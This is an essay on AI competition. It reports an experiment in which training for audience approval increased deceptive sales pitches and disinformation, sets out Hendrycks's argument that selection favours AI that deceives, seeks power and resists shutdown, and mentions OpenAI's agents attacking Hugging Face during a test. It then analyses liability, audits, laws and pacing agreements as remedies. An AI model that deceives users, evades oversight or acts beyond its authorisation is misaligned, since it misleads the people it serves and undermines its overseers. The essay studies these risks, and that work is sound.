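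They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the pitches for misrepresentation of the product, and the statements and posts for disinformation. The table gives the results of the second method.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
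| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou set a goal and left the method to the model, as people did with the profit dial in the dice experiments.

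The effects are smaller than they appear in the paper's abstract, which sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3-point gain in contests won raised deception by less than 6%. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by about 40%, but only from about 9 to 13 in 1,024. The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49. Populist language, which El and Zou also count as a harm, became more common in both models' campaign statements, but a candidate might sincerely want to use it.

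The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income but without a life story. The trained models won contests again. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell by about 6%. Training models to compete for approval seems to increase exaggeration more reliably than it increases the invention of facts.

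Simulated customers predicted real people's preferences fairly well. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch 520 times (56%), almost the same as the simulated result. But these people never received the product. A real buyer who found out that the case isn't silicone could ask for a refund and write a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that such penalties might reduce the deception. They also point out that AI assistants may soon shop for people, and a simulated buyer would then be quite realistic.

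When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's paid service, OpenAI's rules blocked the job with election content. They found no comparable limits on training for sales or for attention on social media, where the temptation for ordinary businesses is greatest.

### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that market competition works on AI as evolution works on animals. Natural selection needs variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in success that depend on those traits. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies offer different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy the ones that sell.

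Hendrycks expects companies to check their AI carefully at first and to drop the checks after months or years without a correction, as the ten insurers did. He argues that an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will usually do better and other companies will copy it. After many generations, which could be very short for software, he expects the most influential AI systems to deceive people, seek power and protect themselves from being switched off, traits he sums up as selfishness. Some developers might build unselfish AI, but he thinks competitors' less scrupulous systems would beat it.

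In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarises a reply he wrote with Simon Friederich. They agree that AI meets the conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too, and most dogs are friendly because breeders choose which ones reproduce. They think only blind selection, where nobody chooses, tends to produce selfishness. They see AI as a domesticated species because people still decide which models to build and release, and customers mostly want AI to be polite and harmless. Some users complain that chatbots have become too cautious.

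The domestication reply to Hendrycks gives good reason to doubt that companies will breed AI that turns on them, but it offers little reassurance to the people a company is willing to harm. Boudry notes that breeders selected some dogs, such as pit bulls, for aggression towards other animals but not towards their owners. An AI that breaks the law without getting caught is similarly loyal to its company and dangerous to everyone else.

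Boudry also argues that fierce competition can make products safer, as it did in aviation. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers know their own lives are at risk, while the insurer's customers rarely learn about a wrongful refusal until it happens to them, and users of flattering chatbots prefer the flattery. His other example is nuclear power, which he says became very safe mainly because the public feared radiation, though he thinks the resulting rules are now far too strict. That example is better evidence for the effect of political pressure than for the effect of consumer choice.

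Boudry agrees that AI could become dangerous if superintelligent systems competed without human control, so much of his disagreement with Hendrycks is about how long people will keep choosing among AI systems. Boudry sees no sign that they are about to stop, while Hendrycks expects them to hand over the choice by letting AI develop the next generation of AI. Darwin observed, in a passage Boudry quotes, that breeders can select only for traits they can see. Similarly, a company that picks its models by sales figures selects for one visible trait and accepts whatever other traits come with it.

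### Growth as the cause

Others think the underlying fault is in the economy AI is entering. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI can't serve human wellbeing if developers build it in an economy whose goal is endless growth. They draw on post-growth economics, a family of views that rich countries should stop treating growth in output as a goal. In their view, companies race because they must expand profits and market share, and an advanced AI with the same aim could treat people as one more resource.

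They would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several basic needs at once without pushing any of them to an extreme. Their proposals include caps on data centres' energy use, collective ownership of AI companies, a guaranteed job for everyone and a preference for AI tools over AI that acts on its own. Across 417 occupations, they found that the jobs most exposed to automation, by estimates from 2013, tended to be less satisfying, but the pattern weakens or even reverses with estimates from 2023. AI may therefore displace people from work they would rather keep, such as teaching.

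The opposing view is that markets and democratic rules can correct the problem without ending growth. Governments can tax harm, forbid it or make companies disclose it, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. O'Neill and colleagues themselves recommend taxing environmental damage, which a growing economy can also do. As Boudry points out, OpenAI began as a non-profit and still joined the race, so changing a company's legal form does not guarantee that it will stay out of the race. The Soviet Union had no shareholders and still raced to build weapons, though O'Neill and colleagues could answer that its planners pursued growth too.

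I doubt growth is the main cause. The ten insurers compete in a market that isn't growing, and a customer-owned insurer that kept its assessors would still lose members to cheaper rivals. Competition for a fixed number of customers is enough to push insurers to replace their assessors. Ending the pursuit of growth might lower the stakes, but O'Neill and colleagues don't measure by how much. They suggest using existing ecological models of the economy to explore the question.

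One of their ideas conflicts with the argument about disempowerment. They suggest that AGI could one day help societies distribute goods by need instead of price, with citizens choosing among its proposals through direct democracy. People would then depend on AI for both the goods and the options they vote on. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would protect people for long, because whoever shapes the culture also influences how people vote.

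### Whether people would let it happen

The client, the insurer and the official in these accounts all go along with the change. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that real people would fight it. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that speeds up the process, and leave out conflict, protest and changes of mind that could slow or reverse it. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

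Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, just as fear alone can start a bank run. He calls this a social singularity. It could lead to strict limits on AI or to serious social conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public, and that governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they began. This is convincing for a late stage, when machines already do most of the work. Early on, workers can still strike and voters can still remove a government, so Jedlička's objection is stronger. Much depends on whether people can see what is happening and object while they can still change the outcome.

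Adoption figures are not much help in measuring loss of human control, because they count a law firm whose lawyers use AI to find old cases the same way as one that has replaced its lawyers. Labour's share of output has been stable, which is some evidence against large-scale displacement so far, but it may give little warning of later displacement. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

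*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of chatbots. It treats deference to an AI as harmless in itself, since someone who takes good advice may lose nothing. Deferring is harmful if it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. This connects with Kulveit's argument because teams of people and AI could produce work that departs from what people want and still outcompete people working alone by being faster or more capable.

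*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that military officers may similarly lose control in steps too small to detect until they have already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of disempowerment so that researchers can track it over time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For the ten insurers, it would be useful to know how many refusals a person overturned each year, but only the assessors could have supplied that number.

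## Laws, liability and audits that make developers bear the cost of risk

The ten insurers dropped their checks because somebody else paid for the mistakes. The standard economic remedy for such an externality, which Arthur Pigou set out in 1920, is to charge people for the harm their decisions do to others. Even a completely selfish person will then take that harm into account. For a risky AI, the right charge is the expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by its probability.

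A government could tax developers in advance for the risks they create, but officials would then have to estimate those risks. Liability avoids this because a developer pays only if harm occurs. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage and the developer would have to pay for all of it, she faces an expected cost of $10 million. She also knows her system better than any official does, and liability gives her a reason to learn more about it.

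### Why ordinary liability fails for catastrophes

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion wants to release an AI that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But a court can't take more than the firm has, so the firm's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If the release would earn $20 billion, the firm expects to profit by going ahead, even though the expected harm is fifty times what it would earn.

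The same ceiling discourages spending on safety. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $5 billion in expected damages, so a selfish firm wouldn't pay $8 billion for it.

Liability deters a company less when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It usually involves a small company, such as a haulier that carries dangerous chemicals and owns one lorry, but even the richest company in the world could not pay for a large enough harm. Its shareholders have even less to fear, because they can lose only their shares. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to sue, so liability gives developers no reason for caution beyond their own wish to live.

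Liability still works well for harms a firm can pay for. A developer whose agents do $200 million of damage to other companies' computers can compensate those companies in full, if they can prove whose agents did it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the ceiling. When an accident shows that a developer risked a related but far worse harm, he wants courts to charge the developer for that risk too. They would do this by extending punitive damages, which are sums beyond compensation that courts already award against people who behave outrageously.

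Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing the $100 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $10 billion. It also has a 20% chance of a near miss, in which the AI breaks into one hospital's computers when it could as easily have broken into every hospital's. A $50 billion penalty for the near miss has an expected cost of $10 billion, which equals the expected harm, and the firm can afford it. At the original 1% risk, the penalty would have to be $5 trillion, five times what the firm is worth. Penalizing near misses therefore works for small probabilities of enormous harm, but when the probability is high, the required penalty again exceeds what the firm can pay.

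American courts would probably limit damages to far less than that. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so a near miss that did $10 million of damage would usually bring less than $100 million in punitive damages. In 2007 it added that juries may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's damages would punish harm that nobody has yet suffered. A legislature might avoid these limits by imposing a fine instead.

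A $50 billion penalty would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, and the victims of a near miss may be business partners who prefer to settle quietly. In Carlsmith's account, the most worrying systems behave well until they can seize power, so they might never cause a near miss.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. Developers would then pay premiums every year, rather than paying only after something goes wrong. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

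No insurer could cover the full loss from a $100 trillion disaster. The fair premium for a 1% chance of that loss is $1 trillion, while the broker Aon put the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, at $715 billion at the end of 2024. A more realistic law might require $100 billion of cover, for which the fair premium would be $1 billion. That is enough to pay for serious inspections, but the insurer would lose the same $100 billion in a disaster a thousand times larger, so it has no financial reason to guard more carefully against the larger one.

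Under the Price-Anderson Act, the United States has made nuclear operators cover part of the cost of accidents since 1957. Operators buy about $500 million of insurance for each reactor site, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a common fund of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides who pays for any damage beyond that. Each operator can lose money through another's carelessness, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Rival AI companies might police each other in the same way if they all had to pay for one firm's accident. Critics of the Act argue that its cap on liability is a subsidy, since the public bears the costs above it.

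Insurers can draw on millions of past fires and car crashes to set premiums, but they have no such record for rogue AI, so early premiums would be guesses. If those premiums were too low, insurance would make a reckless release look responsible.

### Strict liability

Under the usual rule, negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do, which is a poor standard when they are all racing and cutting corners. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if it was careful.

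The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most when reasonable precautions can't remove the risk. Suppose that a release would earn a firm $2 billion but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. Under negligence, a careful firm would owe nothing for the damage, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would face an expected cost of $5 billion, so it would not. Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence affects how carefully people do something dangerous, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do.

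In the example, strict liability could also stop a release whose benefits exceed its expected harm. This would happen if customers stood to gain $10 billion that the firm couldn't charge them for. Developers would have to pay for others' losses without collecting others' gains, and drug companies have sometimes stopped making useful products for that reason. Strict liability also doesn't increase how much a firm can pay, so Weil combines it with insurance and punitive damages.

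The European Union has taken a step in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim under it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

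### The rules governments have adopted

Lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure, audits and fines over liability for catastrophes, and American states have led. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York has a similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in July 2026. California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September.

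| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable | Documentation for all; risk assessment, security and incident reports for the most capable | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million of yearly revenue | The developer's published safety framework and its incident reports | $1 million per violation |
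| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, plus a filing on who owns the company | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | The same | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813, with criteria due by January 2028 | Auditors who want a state designation | Expertise and conflicts of interest | Loss of the designation |
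| California AB 1405, from January 2029 | Anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law | Registration and independence | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

The three state laws require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In New York and Illinois, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries matter because a dangerous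 model can do harm before any customer uses it.

The European rules go further in the powers they give the Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict the model or take it off the market. The office can also fine a provider for refusing access. Losing European customers for months could cost a company more than any fine.

The White House accord has no comparable force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Donald Trump on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. The directors on such a committee also answer to shareholders, so they have more reason to consider risks to the company than to people outside it. The Federal Trade Commission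 might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but the companies agreed to no specific penalty.

### How the fines compare with the gain from moving first

A fine deters a selfish company if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. In the earlier example, $50 billion worth of computers cost their owner about $27 million a day, so a $1 million fine costs as much as 53 minutes of delay, and a $3 million fine costs less than three hours of delay.

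New York lawmakers cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by nine-tenths, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary of the changes. Even the original fines would not have changed a decision to release a model early, because a day's delay costs a developer about $30 million. Lawmakers also removed a more important provision from the 2025 bill, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

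The European fine is much larger. A company with $50 billion of yearly turnover could owe $1.5 billion, about what it would lose from nearly eight weeks of delay. If it thought it had a one in five chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost would be $300 million, or about 11 days of delay. That might persuade a company to finish a safety test, but it is unlikely to make one wait for years, as the companies in Gan's model would under a common rule. Because the maximum is based on turnover and not on risk, two companies with equal sales would face the same maximum even if one took a risk a hundred times greater.

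Small fines can be enough to enforce inexpensive duties. Publishing a framework costs a large developer very little, anyone can see whether it has done so, and breaking the law would embarrass a company that wants government contracts. The fines are too small to deter a developer when obeying would mean holding back a valuable model.

The state laws leave that decision largely to the developer. In New York and Illinois, a company can be fined for breaking a framework it wrote itself, but it can change any promise that becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause, which these laws would not have prevented. The laws also discourage strict, precise rules, because a developer that adopts them risks more fines than one with vague rules.

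### What an Illinois audit would find

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

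The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assesses its internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether the model is safe to release. An auditor could truthfully approve a company that carefully follows a weak framework. Yearly audits are also slow, since a developer may release several models between them.

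Even so, an audit of this kind would have been useful in 2026, when METR and Redwood Research had not verified the repairs that OpenAI said it had made. A yearly auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company did what it said. Illinois also forbids materially false statements about a company's safety practices, and auditors make such statements riskier to make.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

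In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Even without bribes, an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to give its client the benefit of the doubt.

The new laws address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and from tying the audit fee to the result. AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars auditors from assessing their own work and from negotiating for a job with a company while they audit it. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a position at the company with responsibility for the subject being audited.

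An earlier draft of California's law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets an auditor accept a job there days after finishing a favorable report, as long as nobody discussed the job before the report was finished. An AI company can offer shares worth far more than an auditor's salary, so this is a serious temptation to go easy on the company.

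Both states also let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Frontier developers are few, so an auditor with three clients may lose a third of its income if it loses one over a harsh report. There is good evidence that this arrangement affects what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

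The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model. But Illinois and New York could copy the payment method fairly easily, because both already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law.

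California's SB 813 creates a class of officially approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, which may charge market rates to the companies they assess. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one. Developers have an incentive to do so because an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence if somebody later sues them, though it doesn't settle the case. An early draft would have given certified developers a much stronger legal defence. That would have made audits more popular, but it would also have let a company pay an auditor of its choice for protection from liability.

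In the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says California is acting because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do so. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license auditors and require large developers to hire them, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Licensing would help only if the government were willing to revoke the licences of lenient auditors.

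### Staff who report dangers

Employees often know about a danger before auditors do. An employee who reports one may lose her job and her shares, while everyone else benefits. Reporting therefore has a positive externality, so too few people are likely to speak up.

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In Illinois, a large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and pass the reports to its directors every quarter. New York has none of these rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts contained whistleblower protections and third-party audits, but the final version left them out.

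The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It also applies only to reports made to public authorities or to certain people inside the company. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October did give an outsider details of its designs, as the company suspected, rules like those in Illinois would not have protected them, however good their reasons.

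According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covered employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. The Illinois Act allows no private lawsuits, and its list of violations that can bring a fine doesn't include retaliation, so an employee there would again have to turn to the general law. None of the three states pays whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of large penalties, but even 30% of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, which is small compared with the shares a senior researcher might forfeit.

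### Customers who misuse AI

All of these laws are hard to apply to the landlord who wants to raise rents first for the tenants who know least about their rights. Fraud and theft are crimes with or without an AI, but his plan may be legal.

The European Union bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban applies to users as well as developers. It covers only vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so it may not protect a tenant who hasn't read the housing code. The AI must also distort people's behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm.

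The American state laws cover only extreme misuse. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a bank falls outside the second part of that definition if a person directs the AI through every step. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, where some of the coup scenarios begin. It leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents, such as the insurers' wrongful refusals.

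Lawmakers could make developers pay for part of the damage when customers misuse their products. A developer can block a harmful request for all users at once, which costs much less than catching each user afterwards. In the dice experiments, a ban on cheating in the system prompt or the request made some models refuse, and a company that had to pay for some of the damage from cheating would have a reason to find out which wording worked. But it would also have a reason to read customers' conversations and refuse anything that looked suspicious. Developers who publish their models' weights could do neither, since they can't see how people use the models.

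### How companies shape the rules

AI companies know the technology better than legislators do, and they have the most to lose from strict rules. SB 813 requires California's officials to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is sensible because few other people could write a useful test, but it also gives the companies a say in the standards auditors will use to judge them.

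Illinois lawmakers amended their bill after objections from groups including Anthropic, a safety group and the state's emergency agency. They clarified what audits should cover and how auditors must protect company secrets, delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, and ruled out private lawsuits under it. Some of these changes probably improved the law. The ban on private lawsuits is harder to defend because it leaves enforcement to one elected official who may have little money for it, though it doesn't remove the right to sue under other laws.

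Rules can end up protecting companies even without dishonest lobbying. New York replaced its original computing-power threshold with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, as Morrison Foerster explains. This spares universities and small firms a lot of paperwork. But a start-up with billions from investors and no product could train one of the most powerful models in the country and not count as a large developer, unless it belonged to a bigger group. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about its models. However, the main fines in the New York and Illinois laws apply only to large developers, so it could ignore those duties with little financial penalty.

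Such a company would also have the least to lose in court, like the trailing player in the laboratory race, who could take every risk because he had no winnings to protect. A fee for each large training run, or an insurance requirement based on computing power instead of sales, would make it pay before it caused any harm. Neither measure would apply to a developer that trains and sells its models abroad, so lawmakers who make recklessness more expensive at home would still have to worry about foreign rivals.

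## Agreements that let rivals slow down together

Fines and liability act on one developer at a time. A company that thinks its next model is too dangerous may still build it, because it expects a rival not subject to the same law to build one anyway. An agreement to slow down together could help, even if every party is self-interested, as long as each gains more by keeping it than by cheating.

### What an agreement needs

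In the earlier example, two developers compete for $1 million, each values her own life at $10 million, and there is a 2% chance that everyone dies if either races. Both would do better if neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose they promise not to race and accept an inspector who catches cheating 60% of the time. The fine for getting caught is $1 million, so a cheat pays $600,000 in fines on average. The table shows one developer's expected payoffs.

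| | Her rival holds back | Her rival races |
|---|---|---|
| She holds back | $500,000 | −$200,000 |
| She races | $800,000 without the agreement, $200,000 with it | $300,000 without the agreement, −$300,000 with it |

With the agreement, she does better by holding back whether or not her rival does. Her rival has the same payoffs, so both keep the promise. If the inspector caught only 40% of cheats, she would hold back only if she expected her rival to do the same. If the inspector caught 20%, she would race whatever she expected her rival to do. A heavier fine can make up for weak inspection, but only up to what the cheat can pay.

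Two governments have no court that could collect such a fine, but each can threaten to race again as soon as it finds the other cheating. In the example, a cheat ends up with $300,000 if its rival finds out in time and $800,000 if not, so cheating pays only if the chance of being caught in time is below 60%. Inspection must also be quick, because a rival that learns of the breach after the race is over can't respond.

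If two developers agree to slow down, a third that never signed could gain the advantage they gave up. Under the Montreal Protocol, members stopped trading the restricted chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Making access to advanced chips or large markets conditional on joining might do the same for an AI agreement.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as racing. Inspectors can count chips or measure the computing power used in a training run, but they would struggle to judge whether progress in general was too fast. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, ties the limit to tests. If a model showed dangerous capabilities, its developer and the other developers would pause until they had adequate safeguards. This gives everyone a clear signal, provided that the tests find the danger and nobody has a reason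 to test less rigorously.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

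The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz points out in a blog post supporting the letter, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

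The request commits the signers to little, and OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it without changing their plans. But it addresses the right gap, because the figures above depend mostly on detection, and inspectors can't start work the day after a treaty. The companies may also have learned something about each other from the letter, though most of the signers don't run companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus in the industry that it may soon need to slow down, but that any company would lose too much by doing so alone. If the companies all prefer a joint slowdown to a race, their position is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma in the headline, and evidence that rivals are worried too makes it easier to hold back.

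### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. Earlier in the year he had dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He became convinced that more prudence was necessary because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't claim to have calculated this.

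By pacing he doesn't mean that companies should stop training models. He means that they should take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders should confirm they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
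2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, and take the difficulty of verifying it seriously.

Evaluators would detect violations, companies would set the limit, and diplomacy would bring in the missing participants. Any penalty would have to come from governments, and Amodei asks them to make the first step compulsory.

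He also addresses an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to misbehave in interesting ways, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's model of a race, delay is worthwhile only if safety researchers learn from it, so Amodei's case depends on their learning quickly.

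In November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a framework for pacing the frontier. He says such laws can work alongside a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This can reward caution without any agreement, though only for practices that recruits or customers can see and care about.

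Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but not the other two reasons, and someone strongly convinced by those would decline even a pause that nobody could cheat on.

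### What other companies said and did

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call too, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. By contrast, ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's own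 decision to delay a model.

By December the companies had acted mainly on the first step. Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and about as much access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, conducts a narrow review and needs approval to publish.

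OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
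- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

California had sued OpenAI around the same time over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general called other losses of control, so the company had a legal reason to appear open to scrutiny, in addition to its safety reason for accepting it.

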